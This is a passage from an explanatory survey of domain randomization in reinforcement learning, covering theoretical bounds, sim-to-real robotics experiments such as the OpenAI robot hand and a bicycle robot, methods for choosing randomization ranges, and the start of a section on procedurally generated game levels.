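They acknowledge that the closeness condition may be too strict, since it excludes some sets of dissimilar systems that a single controller can stabilize. It probably excludes the example that shows most clearly why memory helps, their own pair of systems with coefficients of 1.1 and −1.1. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie prove that a different training method keeps the systems stable while it lowers the average cost. But under their standard assumptions, the method may settle on a controller that small adjustments cannot improve, even though a better one exists.

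### Fitting the range to data

When training rarely draws anything close to reality, data from the real system can help narrow the range. Fujinami and colleagues (2025) analyze this for LQR. Engineers run $N$ experiments on the real system, estimate its parameters, and randomize uniformly over the region that remains plausible given the data. With enough experiments, the extra cost compared with the best controller falls in proportion to $1/N$, and no method can achieve a faster rate. The bound also contains a term proportional to the variance of the training distribution, so it would not shrink to zero if the range stayed wide.

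The conditions for this theorem can be extremely strict. In an example from Fujinami and colleagues, a system's true coefficient is 1.05. A general result guarantees that one controller will work for all coefficients within about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ of that value, and the theorem on domain randomization uses the same formula to limit the width of the training range. Yet a direct calculation shows that one controller stabilizes every coefficient from 0.3 to 1.8, so the general conditions are sufficient but far from necessary.

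Fickinger and colleagues study a similar idea beyond linear systems, which they call offline domain randomization. They fit a normal distribution over simulator parameters to a log of transitions from the real system, choosing the mean and spread that make the log most likely. As the log grows, the distribution concentrates on the true parameters, and eventually more than half of all draws fall within any chosen distance of them. In the example with five parameters, that would reduce the factor on the main term from 100,000 to less than 2.

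This result requires that the simulator's family include the real system and that the data distinguish the true parameters from the alternatives. Without such data, the method can only narrow the parameters down to a set of values that all fit the log equally well. If nobody tried the blue key while recording the log, the log contains no evidence about whether that key works.

Both approaches address uncertainty about a system that they assume stays the same after data collection. A log from the period when the yellow key worked would concentrate training on that rule, and the better the fit, the less practice the agent would get with the blue key. Narrowing the range can thus reduce the current sim-to-real gap while leaving the agent less prepared for a later change.

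Fickinger and colleagues also consider a real system outside the simulator's family. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between any outcome's probability in the fitted model and its probability in reality. The bound on the gap then has an extra term of order $H^2\Delta$. For an episode of 1,000 steps, and with a constant of 1, this term exceeds the trivial limit of 1,000 once $\Delta$ is above 0.001. After an unforeseen key swap, $\Delta$ is 1 because the blue key now opens a door that it never opened in the model. This makes the bound useless, even though everything else in the room is unchanged.

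Fujinami and colleagues leave this kind of mismatch to future work. They note that robustness to it may be a key reason domain randomization succeeds in robotics, so the theory may not yet explain the cases that matter most in practice.

### What a robust agent must have learned

The theorems so far give conditions under which training produces a good policy. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, instead prove that an agent that does well under many changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it, meaning which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. More precisely, an observer who saw the agent's decisions under all those changes could reconstruct the model from them. If the agent always decides optimally, the reconstruction is exact in almost all environments. If its losses are small, the errors in the reconstructed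 probabilities are at most roughly proportional to those losses.

In a simplified example, an agent bets on whether a machine will jam, and the true probability is 0.2. An experimenter tells the agent that somebody will force a jam with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the machine alone. The chance of a jam is then $q + 0.2(1-q)$, which reaches one half at $q = 0.375$. An optimal agent switches its bet at that point, so an observer who sees the switch can calculate the 0.2 from the value of $q$. Repeating the test with the machine held hot and then cold shows how temperature affects jams.

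The theorem covers changes that fix a variable or alter it by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, along with random mixtures of such changes. The agent must cope with such changes to every variable in the environment. It is told which change has occurred, which makes its task easier, so an agent that has to work out the change needs at least as much knowledge. The proof does not cover the room with two keys, because it assumes that the agent's decision has no effect on the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. A change that introduces a new variable does not fit naturally into their framework. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for agents that can pursue a wide range of goals.

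Varied training may still fail to produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn one if its training data do not determine it. For instance, an agent generally cannot tell from records of temperatures and jams whether heat causes jams or jams cause heat. Domain randomization should help, because setting the temperature at random in a simulator is in effect an experiment that tests whether heat causes jams. But it helps only with the features that designers chose to vary.

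## How well has randomization carried robots from simulation to reality?

The theorems compare a trained policy with the best possible policy for the real environment, but nobody knows the best possible policy for a robot hand. Robotics researchers instead train policies with and without randomization and test them on the same robot, or compare a policy's results in simulation with its results on the robot. Policies trained with randomization do better in nearly all of these comparisons, often by a wide margin. But most of the comparisons use only 10 to 30 real trials per policy, so small differences mean little.

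### Finding objects in photographs

Tobin and colleagues tested their object-locating networks on 480 webcam photographs of eight simple shapes, such as cones and cubes. A third of the photographs showed the object alone, a third added clutter, and in the rest another object also hid part of it. The average error was about 1.5 centimeters, at least three times the error on simulated images, so randomization did not remove the whole difference. The estimates were still accurate enough for a robot using a standard motion planner to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

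They also trained networks with one kind of variation left out. Training without clutter raised the average error only slightly for an object on its own, from 1.3 to 1.5 centimeters, but raised it from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters in cluttered photographs. Keeping the simulated camera in one place had a smaller effect, and leaving out image noise had almost none. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell markedly if the images drew on fewer than 1,000 different textures.

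The clutter result suggests that variation protects a network mainly against the kind of difference it was trained on. That protection can extend to new examples of the same kind. A network trained to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes also found it among other groceries, and the robot picked up the can in 9 of 10 attempts.

A later OpenAI project directly compared training with and without randomization. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained networks to estimate a cube's position and orientation from three cameras. Without randomized images, the average orientation error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. Random guessing would average about 127 degrees, so the network did no better than chance on real images. With randomization, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 in reality.

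### Pushing a puck

Those networks only had to interpret images. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomized the simulated physics while training a policy to control a robot arm. The arm had to push a puck to within 7 centimeters of a random target on a table.

They varied 95 parameters. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its default value, and the damping of each joint ranged from a fifth to 20 times its default. The puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5. They also varied the table's height, the strength of the arm's position controller, the time between actions and the noise in the sensor readings. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently when given the same commands.

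| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, randomized training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Network given the last eight states and actions, randomized training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless network, randomized training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless network, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The two memoryless networks differ only in their training, and the difference between 0 of 10 and 8 of 12 is too large to attribute to chance. The evidence that memory helps is weaker, because chance could plausibly explain the difference between 67% and 89% with so few trials. However, the recurrent network also learned faster and did better in simulation.

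Peng and colleagues then held one feature fixed at a time while training the recurrent policy. Success on the robot fell to 64% with fixed masses for the parts of the arm, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a constant time between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. Randomizing only masses and friction would therefore have left out the two features that mattered most here.

In a final test, they attached a bag of potato chips to the bottom of the puck. The bag lowered the friction and changed how the puck touched the table, but the policy still succeeded 91% of the time. The simulation never included a bag, but friction in training varied by a factor of 50, so the bag's main effect, lower friction, was probably within that range.

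### Turning a block in a robot hand

Turning an object in a robot hand is hard to simulate well because the hand constantly makes and breaks contact with the object. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for a five-fingered robot hand to rotate a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

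Their simulator only roughly modeled the hand. For example, it applied forces directly to the joints, whereas tendons pull the real fingers. They first calibrated it against the robot and then varied many parameters around the calibrated values: masses by up to 50%, friction by up to 30% and the block's dimensions by up to 5%. They added crude substitutes for effects the simulator lacked, such as delayed actions, slack in the motors, small random forces on the block and position markers that briefly froze. Realistic touch readings would have been hard to simulate, so they also withheld the hand's touch sensors from the policy, which reduced the mismatch without any randomization.

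To find out which variations mattered, they trained five policies and gave each ten trials on the robot, alternating between policies in case the hand changed during testing. The policy trained with every variation reached a median of 13 targets, and the one trained with none reached 0. Leaving out either the variation in physics or the substitutes for missing effects gave a median of 2. Without noise in the observations the median was 8.5, which is hard to distinguish from 13 because the full policy's trials ranged from 1 to 50. Leaving out the noise mattered more when cameras, rather than a precise motion-capture system, tracked the block, lowering the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

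Andrychowicz and colleagues also compared policies with and without memory, all trained with full randomization. On the robot, the recurrent policy's median was 13, compared with 3.5 and 3 for two memoryless versions, which often got stuck. These tests took place at different times, so changes in the hand may have contributed to the gap. But in a simulator without randomization, memoryless and recurrent policies learned equally well, which suggests that memory became useful because the environment varied. Although the recurrent network wasn't trained to estimate size, after five seconds of handling a simulated block, its internal state could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

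The policy was still much worse on the robot than in simulation, where its median score was the maximum of 50. Some failures had causes that the simulator did not represent, such as the block's edge catching in a screw hole. A brief attempt with a ball achieved only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because the researchers had not randomized anything related to rolling. Randomization also increased the simulated experience the policy needed to reach the same level of performance, from 3 years to about 100.

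### Ranges that widen during training

Choosing the ranges by hand took months of going back and forth between the simulator and the robot. Akkaya and colleagues automated this step with a method they called automatic domain randomization. It starts with every physical parameter fixed at its calibrated value, so each range has zero width. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one parameter at random, and pick either the lower or the upper end of its current range.
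2. Set that parameter to exactly the chosen end, and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the current policy in this environment and record how many targets it reaches.
4. Once enough results have accumulated for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inward. Otherwise, leave it where it is.
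5. Discard those results and continue.

Between these tests, the program draws every parameter from its current range and trains the policy in the resulting environments. The ranges grow as the policy improves. In simulations of the block task, gravity ended up varying from 6 to 14 meters per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the block's mass from 23 to 179 grams.

The method runs entirely in simulation. A range stops growing when the policy starts to fail at its edge, whereas methods that fit ranges to real data are meant to keep them close to real conditions. The method widens ranges only for parameters that someone has listed. To represent unmodeled physical effects, Akkaya and colleagues added disturbances from neural networks with random weights.

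They first tested the method on the block task, with ten real trials per policy. They measured the ranges' overall width by averaging the natural logarithms of the individual widths, so an increase of 0.69 means the ranges are typically twice as wide.

| Policy | Width | Median in simulation | Median on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as first reported | – | 50 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | – | 50 | 2 |
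| New policy, hand-set ranges | – | 50 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, early in training | −0.88 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Automatic ranges, midway | −0.14 | 50 | 2 |
| Automatic ranges, after 14 days | 0.13 | 50 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | 0.39 | 50 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the new policy with hand-set ranges and the policy with automatic ranges after 14 days. Both used the same network and training settings and trained for the same length of time, and their real-world medians were 1 and 11.5. It is harder to tell how much of the later improvement came from wider ranges, because the first three policies with automatic ranges are snapshots of a single training run, and those with wider ranges had also trained for longer. The longest run also used more computing power.

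Simulation was a poor guide to these differences. Policies with a simulated median of 50 had real medians anywhere from 1 to 42.

### The Rubik's cube

Akkaya and colleagues then used the method to train the hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An existing program worked out the sequence of moves, and the hand had to carry them out. It could turn the top face by 90 degrees or flip the whole cube to bring a different face to the top.

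To make the test repeatable, the researchers gave the hand a solved cube and had it apply one fixed scramble, which is as hard as undoing it. The scramble required 26 face turns and 17 flips. The best policy, trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, completed all 43 moves in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of them in 6 of 10. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the hand relied on cameras alone, it completed half the moves in 2 trials and never finished. A policy trained with manually set randomization ranges averaged fewer than two moves before failing.

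The researchers also disturbed the real hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it and the cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not encountered any of these disturbances in training, but it still completed several turns and flips under each one. The researchers did not measure success rates, so we can't tell how much the disturbances worsened its performance.

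The researchers measured only in simulation whether the policy worked out the physics of its environment. In each of 10,000 trials, the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. Without interference, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds each. This improvement could mean the policy was learning about the cube as it handled it, but each trial also began with the cube in a random position, which made the first flip harder.

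To distinguish between the two explanations, they erased the network's memory after the 10th and 30th flips and left the hand and cube where they were. The next flip took noticeably longer, and later flips got faster again. The policy had evidently been using information from earlier in the trial, and could recover it. The policy rarely failed after an erasure, probably because the hand already had a good grip on the cube.

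In other trials, Akkaya and colleagues kept the policy's memory but drew new values for all the randomized parameters. The flips again slowed and then sped up, but the policy failed more often than it had after its memory was erased. They suggest that it kept acting in ways that suited the old physics. An outdated memory may therefore be worse than an empty one, as it was for the controller in the motor example that wrongly assumed a coefficient of 1.2.

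Finally, the researchers locked a random joint of the hand partway through a trial. Failures rose sharply and then gradually declined, but the policy never quite matched its performance in trials where the joint had been locked from the start. It may have relied too heavily on what it had learned about the working hand, or it may have had less practice with the broken one.

The policy's memory held more information about the Rubik's cube's size than about its mass. When the researchers trained a small separate network to read that memory, the network predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy. For mass, its accuracy was only 50% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The hand moved the cube slowly and deliberately, so the cube's mass probably made little difference. In the block task, where the hand tossed the block around, the memory held more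 information about mass.

These tests are good evidence that a policy with fixed weights can adapt during use. However, when the physics changed, the new values came from the same ranges as in training, so the policy only had to adapt to the kind of variation it had trained on.

### A standard ingredient

Randomization is now a routine part of training legged and humanoid robots in simulation, and Isaac Lab, a toolkit for such training, includes functions for it. Automatic randomization ranges remain in use. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), a paper on how robot hands explore during training, uses them in a benchmark where a simulated hand repeatedly turns a large cube.

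Simulated results alone can give the wrong impression of what randomization contributes, as a comparison from November 2026 shows. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) built a system that drives a two-wheeled robot down a mountain bike trail in Zurich. The robot must balance constantly, so small simulator errors can matter a great deal. In training, they varied friction between 0.5 and 1.2, mass by 10% either way and the center of mass by up to 3 centimeters. They also pushed the robot at random intervals and corrupted its sensor readings.

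They trained one policy with these variations and one without, then tested both on simulated trails at five levels of difficulty with the randomization turned off. The unrandomized policy stayed upright more often, surviving 95% of runs at the easiest level and 88% at the hardest, compared with 94% and 78% for the randomized policy. The unrandomized policy was slightly slower, at 2.6 meters per second instead of 2.7. The real robot vibrated strongly and fell immediately when it ran unrandomized policies.

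Jenelten and colleagues do not say how many times they tried this. They also removed the sensor noise together with the physical variation, so the comparison cannot show which of the two prevented the vibrations. But judged by the simulated results alone, randomization appeared to make the robot less reliable.

Even with randomization, the real robot fell more often than the simulated one. The team spent months adjusting both the randomization and an indoor course with a slalom, a ramp and a staircase. The resulting policy succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and 8 of 10 real ones. Outdoors, six of the team's 79 runs together covered the trail's 946 meters, but a typical run ended after about 74 meters. In 20 of the 67 failures the team analyzed, the wheels slipped on dry gravel, even though the team had tried to choose a cautious range for friction. In another 14, the robot hit roots, thin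 trunks or other obstacles too narrow to appear on its map of the ground, a problem that more variation in mass or friction would not have solved.

### Differences that stay the same

In all these projects, randomization mainly had to make up for simulator errors that existed before training began. The designers knew roughly what those errors were, so they could measure the robot, center the ranges on the measurements, and adjust them after seeing how a policy failed. Jenelten and colleagues, for example, found that varying the strength of the motors' response had no clear benefit on their bicycle, and settled on fewer parameters with wider ranges than an earlier project with the same robot had used. Designers can't tune the ranges this way in advance for a change that comes after deployment.

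The block-turning policy from 2018 did much worse after its robot hand was modified. By 2019, the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and changed the limits on the motors' force. On the modified hand, the old policy's median fell from 13 targets to 2, even though the policy had memory and had trained with varied friction, masses and motor strengths. Akkaya and colleagues presume that the changes to their setup caused the drop, but they did not test the changes separately. The policy with the widest automatic ranges reached a median of 42 on the modified hand, but by then the team had also updated the simulator to match the new hardware.

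Between April 8 and April 24, the trees along the bicycle robot's trail grew new leaves, which changed the colors and shadows on the ground. The vision system had learned from labeled photographs of the trail, and it now marked 12% of the path the robot drove as impassable, up from 3%. On the lower part of the trail, the median run fell from 77 meters to 25, and the team stopped testing after ten runs. They recorded new footage, retrained the part of the network that labels the ground, and added a filter to fill gaps in the map. In early May, the median was back to 74 meters. The filter may account for some of the recovery. The robot's control policy had trained with extensive randomization, but the team still dealt with the change by noticing it and retraining.

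Neither of these changes altered the rules of the task. Suppose that, after training, turning the top face of the Rubik's cube also turned the bottom one. The hand might still manage each turn, since it had practiced with cubes of many sizes and weights. But the program that plans the moves would still use the old rules, so its sequence would no longer solve the cube.

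## How wide should the range be, and what does width cost?

A training range that is too narrow may leave out conditions the robot will meet, but one that is too wide makes training harder and may produce a policy that is cautious even where caution is unnecessary.

The motor example, in which a controller with gain $k$ acts through a motor of unknown strength $b$, shows where the caution comes from. Suppose training draws $b$ uniformly between $1-w$ and $1+w$, and chooses the fixed gain with the smallest average squared error after one step. That gain is

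$$k = \frac{1.2}{1 + w^2/3}$$

Without variation, the gain $k$ is 1.2, which removes the whole error in one step when $b = 1$. If $b$ ranges from 0.3 to 1.7, the gain falls to 1.03 and leaves 17% of the error at $b = 1$. If the range runs from −1 to 3, which includes a reversed motor, the gain falls to 0.51 and leaves 69%. The controller is now slower on an ordinary motor and still cannot handle a reversed one.

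Training with a little variation can reduce training reward only slightly. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a simulated pole-balancing quadrotor whose mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10%. The policy trained with this variation had an average reward of 398 during training, compared with 428 for a policy trained without it. On 1,000 randomized test episodes, the policy trained with variation scored 643 and the other scored 440.

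Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, found that randomization made a four-legged robot, the Laikago, trot more slowly and brought little benefit. Its top speed was 1.1 meters per second without randomization and 0.9 with it, both in simulation and on the real robot. The policies trained without randomization already transferred well, and one of them trotted with an extra 10 kilograms on the robot's back. The simulator's errors were already small. The manufacturer's figure for body mass is usually within 5% of the true value, and the delay between sensing and acting was under 4 milliseconds.

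Randomization also did not make up for poor designs. When Xie and colleagues withheld the robot's velocity from the policy or made the motor control much stiffer, transfer failed with or without randomization. They conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. The puck-pushing arm and the bicycle robot did need it, probably because their simulators had larger errors that mattered for the task.

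Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) show both sides of the tradeoff in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. They used three sets of ranges to train a 100-kilogram humanoid to walk at a commanded speed in one simulator, then tested it in another with a forward command of 0.8 meters per second.

| Training range | Mass of each body part, relative to nominal | Longest delay | Forward-velocity error |
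|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The ranges for friction, motor strength and other features widened along with those for mass and delay, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. Sideways and turning performance barely changed. The researchers had tuned the reference range to balance robustness against accuracy, so its top result is unsurprising. It is more informative that the wide range beat the narrow one even though the test used nominal settings. The difference between the two simulators was apparently enough to worsen the narrow range's results.

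In another simulated test, Cha and colleagues added a spring to every joint, which none of the ranges covered. Policies trained with ordinary randomization fell or stood still. The paper's own method disturbs the joints with forces from a neural network whose weights change at random each episode, so the disturbance depends on how the robot is moving. The only physical parameter it varies is a delay. Policies trained this way still walked at 0.36 meters per second with the springs attached.

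### Setting ranges by hand

Designers usually give each parameter a lower and an upper limit and draw its value uniformly between them, independently of the other parameters. If the trained policy fails on the robot, they change the limits and train again.

A failed transfer gives little guidance about which range limits to change. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that the real system is not guaranteed to lie within the chosen ranges, and *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adds that fixed ranges cannot fully capture extremes such as a large change in payload.

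Drawing parameters independently can also produce combinations that make no physical sense. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that these combinations can teach a policy to ignore differences it should respond to. For precise tasks, it recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. Xie and colleagues similarly advise varying only the parameters that matter.

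### Training more on the informative variants

When training variants are drawn uniformly, most of them can be ones the agent already handles. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a simulated lunar lander whose main engine varies in strength from 8 to 20. Weak engines make landing hard, but only a quarter of uniform draws fall between 8 and 11. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than an agent trained on all of it.

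In this example, the researchers already knew which variants were hard. Active Domain Randomization searches for them during training:

1. A group of small networks, the samplers, proposes parameter settings within limits set by the designers.
2. The agent runs in each proposed variant and in a reference environment with the default settings.
3. Another network, the discriminator, estimates whether each run came from a proposed variant or the reference environment. A sampler earns more reward when the discriminator can easily tell that its variant is not the reference.
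4. The agent trains on its runs in the proposed variants. The samplers and the discriminator also update their weights.

The update rule pushes the samplers apart so they do not all propose the same variant. As the agent masters a variant, its runs there start to resemble its runs in the reference environment, and the reward for proposing that variant falls. In the lander task, sampling stayed roughly even for the first 650,000 steps. It then concentrated on strong engines until the agent could handle them, then shifted toward weak ones.

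Mehta and colleagues also tested the method on two small real robot arms, with 125 trials per method in each setting. It performed about as well as uniform randomization or better than it, and its results varied less.

The search can go wrong if the limits include impossible variants. When the engine's range started at 6 instead of 8, the samplers concentrated on engines too weak for any safe landing, and the agent learned a useless policy. Mehta and colleagues consider this useful because they could use the samplers' proposals to identify which part of the range to remove before testing on a robot.

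The method also treats unusual behavior as a sign of difficulty, which could be a mistake when rules vary. In the room with two keys, a competent agent fetches a different key under each rule. The discriminator could always tell the two variants apart, so the samplers would probably keep proposing the blue-key rule long after the agent had mastered it.

### Widening only while the agent succeeds

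Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, avoid most impossible variants by making success a condition for further widening. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the most spread-out training distribution in which the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathcal{H}(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success}) \ge \alpha$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(p)$ measures how spread out the distribution is. For one parameter drawn uniformly, it is the natural logarithm of the range's width. The designers define success for the task and set $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in the experiments. The program repeats four steps:

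1. Draw a batch of variants from the current distribution, run the policy in each, and record which runs succeed.
2. Train the policy on those runs.
3. Use the same runs to estimate the success rate under slightly different distributions. A run counts for more if the new distribution would draw its variant more often.
4. If the estimated success rate is at least $\alpha$, move to the most spread-out nearby distribution that keeps it there. If it is too low, retreat toward the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate.

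Automatic domain randomization, which was used to train the robot hand for the Rubik's cube, tests one end of one parameter's range at a time. DORAEMON can adjust every parameter at once and needs no separate test episodes.

In one of the paper's examples, a cart must hold its position on a frictionless slope. If the cart can push with half its weight, the steepest slope it can hold is 30 degrees. If the slope is drawn uniformly between equal limits in either direction, $\alpha = 0.5$ lets the limits grow to 60 degrees, where half of the draws are too steep to hold. A higher $\alpha$ would waste fewer episodes but stop the widening earlier. In the paper's tests on this task, policies learned to handle all the feasible slopes at every value of $\alpha$ tested.

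How the range grows can make a large difference on harder tasks. In one study, researchers trained a robot arm to push a box whose weight was off-center to within 3 centimeters of a target, and varied 17 parameters. They tested each method in 10,000 simulated runs across the full range and 30 runs on the real arm.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% |
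| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR, which learns a normal distribution | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

With 30 real runs, the difference between 47% and 60% could easily be chance. The failure of full-range training is much clearer, since none of the ten policies trained that way learned anything useful. In six simulated benchmark tasks, DORAEMON also beat full-range training, even where its distribution eventually grew to the full range. So part of the harm from a wide range comes from training on every variant at once, and widening the range gradually can reduce it.

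Widening the range gradually would not remove the caution in the motor example, because the best fixed gain is the same whatever the order of training. Giving the policy memory can help. DORAEMON's policy receives a short history of observations and actions. On the real arm, a light touch was enough to reveal the box's off-center weight, and the gripper then moved to compensate.

In a later test by other researchers, *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DORAEMON performed about as well as hand-tuned uniform ranges, so its main benefit there was to save the tuning. DORAEMON adjusts each parameter's distribution separately, so it cannot represent a rule such as "heavy boxes only on slippery tables." *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) uses a more flexible distribution and reports a particular advantage when the solvable variants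 lie off-center or depend on combinations of parameters.

### Fitting the distribution to the real system

Methods that work only in simulation can find out what the agent is able to learn, but not where reality lies. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, use recorded data for that purpose:

1. Record the real robot's movements, either by running a safe policy or by guiding the arm by hand.
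2. Guess a mean and a spread for each simulator parameter, and draw many sets of parameters from that distribution.
3. Put the simulator into each recorded state, apply the recorded action under every set of parameters, and collect the predicted next states.
4. Calculate how likely the real next state is, given the average and spread of those predictions.
5. Adjust the means and spreads to make the recorded data more likely, and repeat from step 2.
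6. Train the policy in simulation on the final distribution.

The designers also have to decide how much of the mismatch between simulation and recording to treat as sensor noise. If they allow for too little, the method widens the range to account for the remaining noise, and if they allow for too much, the range shrinks to a single point.

A test with a simulated one-legged hopper shows the effect of the spread. When the simulator was accurate, the method found the true masses and reduced the spreads almost to zero. The researchers then set the torso's mass 1 kilogram too low and held it there, so the method compensated by shifting the other three masses and giving them standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 kilograms. A policy trained on this distribution did almost as well in the correct simulator as one trained there. Policies trained on a single best estimate of each mass did much worse.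 A different fitting method gave standard deviations of about 1.5 kilograms, and its policies hopped forward cautiously and more slowly.

DROPO needed only 13 seconds of hand-guided movement to beat the other methods at pushing a lopsided box with a real robot arm. The spreads it fitted were tiny, about 0.1 grams for a box with an estimated mass of 1.1 kilograms, so its advantage probably came from better central estimates rather than from the width of the range.

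Another approach tests policies on the target system and adjusts the training distribution to improve their scores. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, did this with a second simulator in place of the real world. The resulting policies outperformed those trained on the default distribution by an average of 102% for a hopping robot and 80% for a walking one. The default was crude, giving every parameter a variance of 1 regardless of its units, so the gains might have been smaller over a carefully chosen distribution. The method also requires training a new policy for each distribution it tries.

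Both approaches need informative data. Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2022), in *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*, point out that a trial gives no information about an object if the robot arm was supposed to push it but missed. A poor intermediate policy can therefore stall a method that relies on new trials, but not one that uses a fixed recording.

### Eighteen tasks and five levels of coverage

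The studies so far mostly compare whole methods, so they show little about the effect of width alone. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) varied width systematically on 18 simulated control tasks, such as walking, spinning an object with a finger and balancing a pole on a cart. They used three learning algorithms: PPO, which learns from fresh runs of the current policy; SAC, which also reuses stored experience; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it.

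They trained each algorithm without randomization and at four levels of coverage. The numbers below multiply each feature's nominal value.

| Range | Body mass | Joint damping | Motor strength | Friction | Link length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
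| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |
| Shifted test | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.50–2.00 | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

Two test sets contained 15 environments each. The first used values close to nominal, within the narrow training ranges, and the second, the shifted test, used only values outside them. The broad and extensive ranges include every shifted variant. The moderate ranges cover part of each feature's shifted range, but if the features vary independently and uniformly, only about one in 84 shifted variants has all five values inside the moderate ranges.

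Broad and extensive training did not consistently do best on the shifted test, as we would expect if coverage were what mattered. On some tasks, narrow or moderate training did as well or better. In the finger-spinning task, narrow training performed strongly with all three algorithms, although every test variant lay outside its range. On the near-nominal test, narrow randomization often improved on no randomization, but widening the ranges further could undo the gain.

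Hamed and colleagues suggest that wider ranges make the learning problem harder and spread experience more thinly. The table shows that, with independent draws, all five features fall in the near-nominal test range in about one in 38 episodes under broad training and about one in 600 under extensive training.

None of the three algorithms consistently benefited more from randomization than the others. They differed more in training speed. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer environment steps, but PPO often reached good performance in less time because it ran 2,048 copies of the environment in parallel. The other two used their standard setups, which did not do this, so the comparison reflects common practice more than the algorithms themselves.

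Hamed and colleagues trained each policy several times but tested transfer only on the best run, so the results indicate what each level of coverage can achieve, not what a typical run will. All the tests took place in simulation, and the paper plots transfer for only five of the tasks. Still, when even the best run falls short on variants within its training range, that is good evidence that coverage is not sufficient.

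A policy can also work slightly outside its training range, so the range does not always have to cover every value the policy will meet. Xie and colleagues' trotting robot tolerated delays of up to 17 milliseconds without training on any delay, and up to 32 milliseconds after training with delays of up to 20. The motor example suggests why. The gain of 1.2 is the best choice for $b = 1$ alone, but it keeps the error shrinking for any $b$ between 0.17 and 1.83. The size of this margin depends on the task and the policy, and it can't be determined from the limits of the training range.

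## Does practice on many generated levels carry over to new ones?

Robotics projects usually vary numbers such as masses and delays. In a video game, a program can build a new level for every episode, which gives the agent far more variety. Researchers can also count the levels an agent practices on and then test it on other levels made by the same program.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a program generates the levels. The player starts at the far left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode. The program starts from a seed, a whole number that determines all of its later "random" choices, so the same seed always produces the same level. It first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections, their length and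 height, and the frequency of obstacles.

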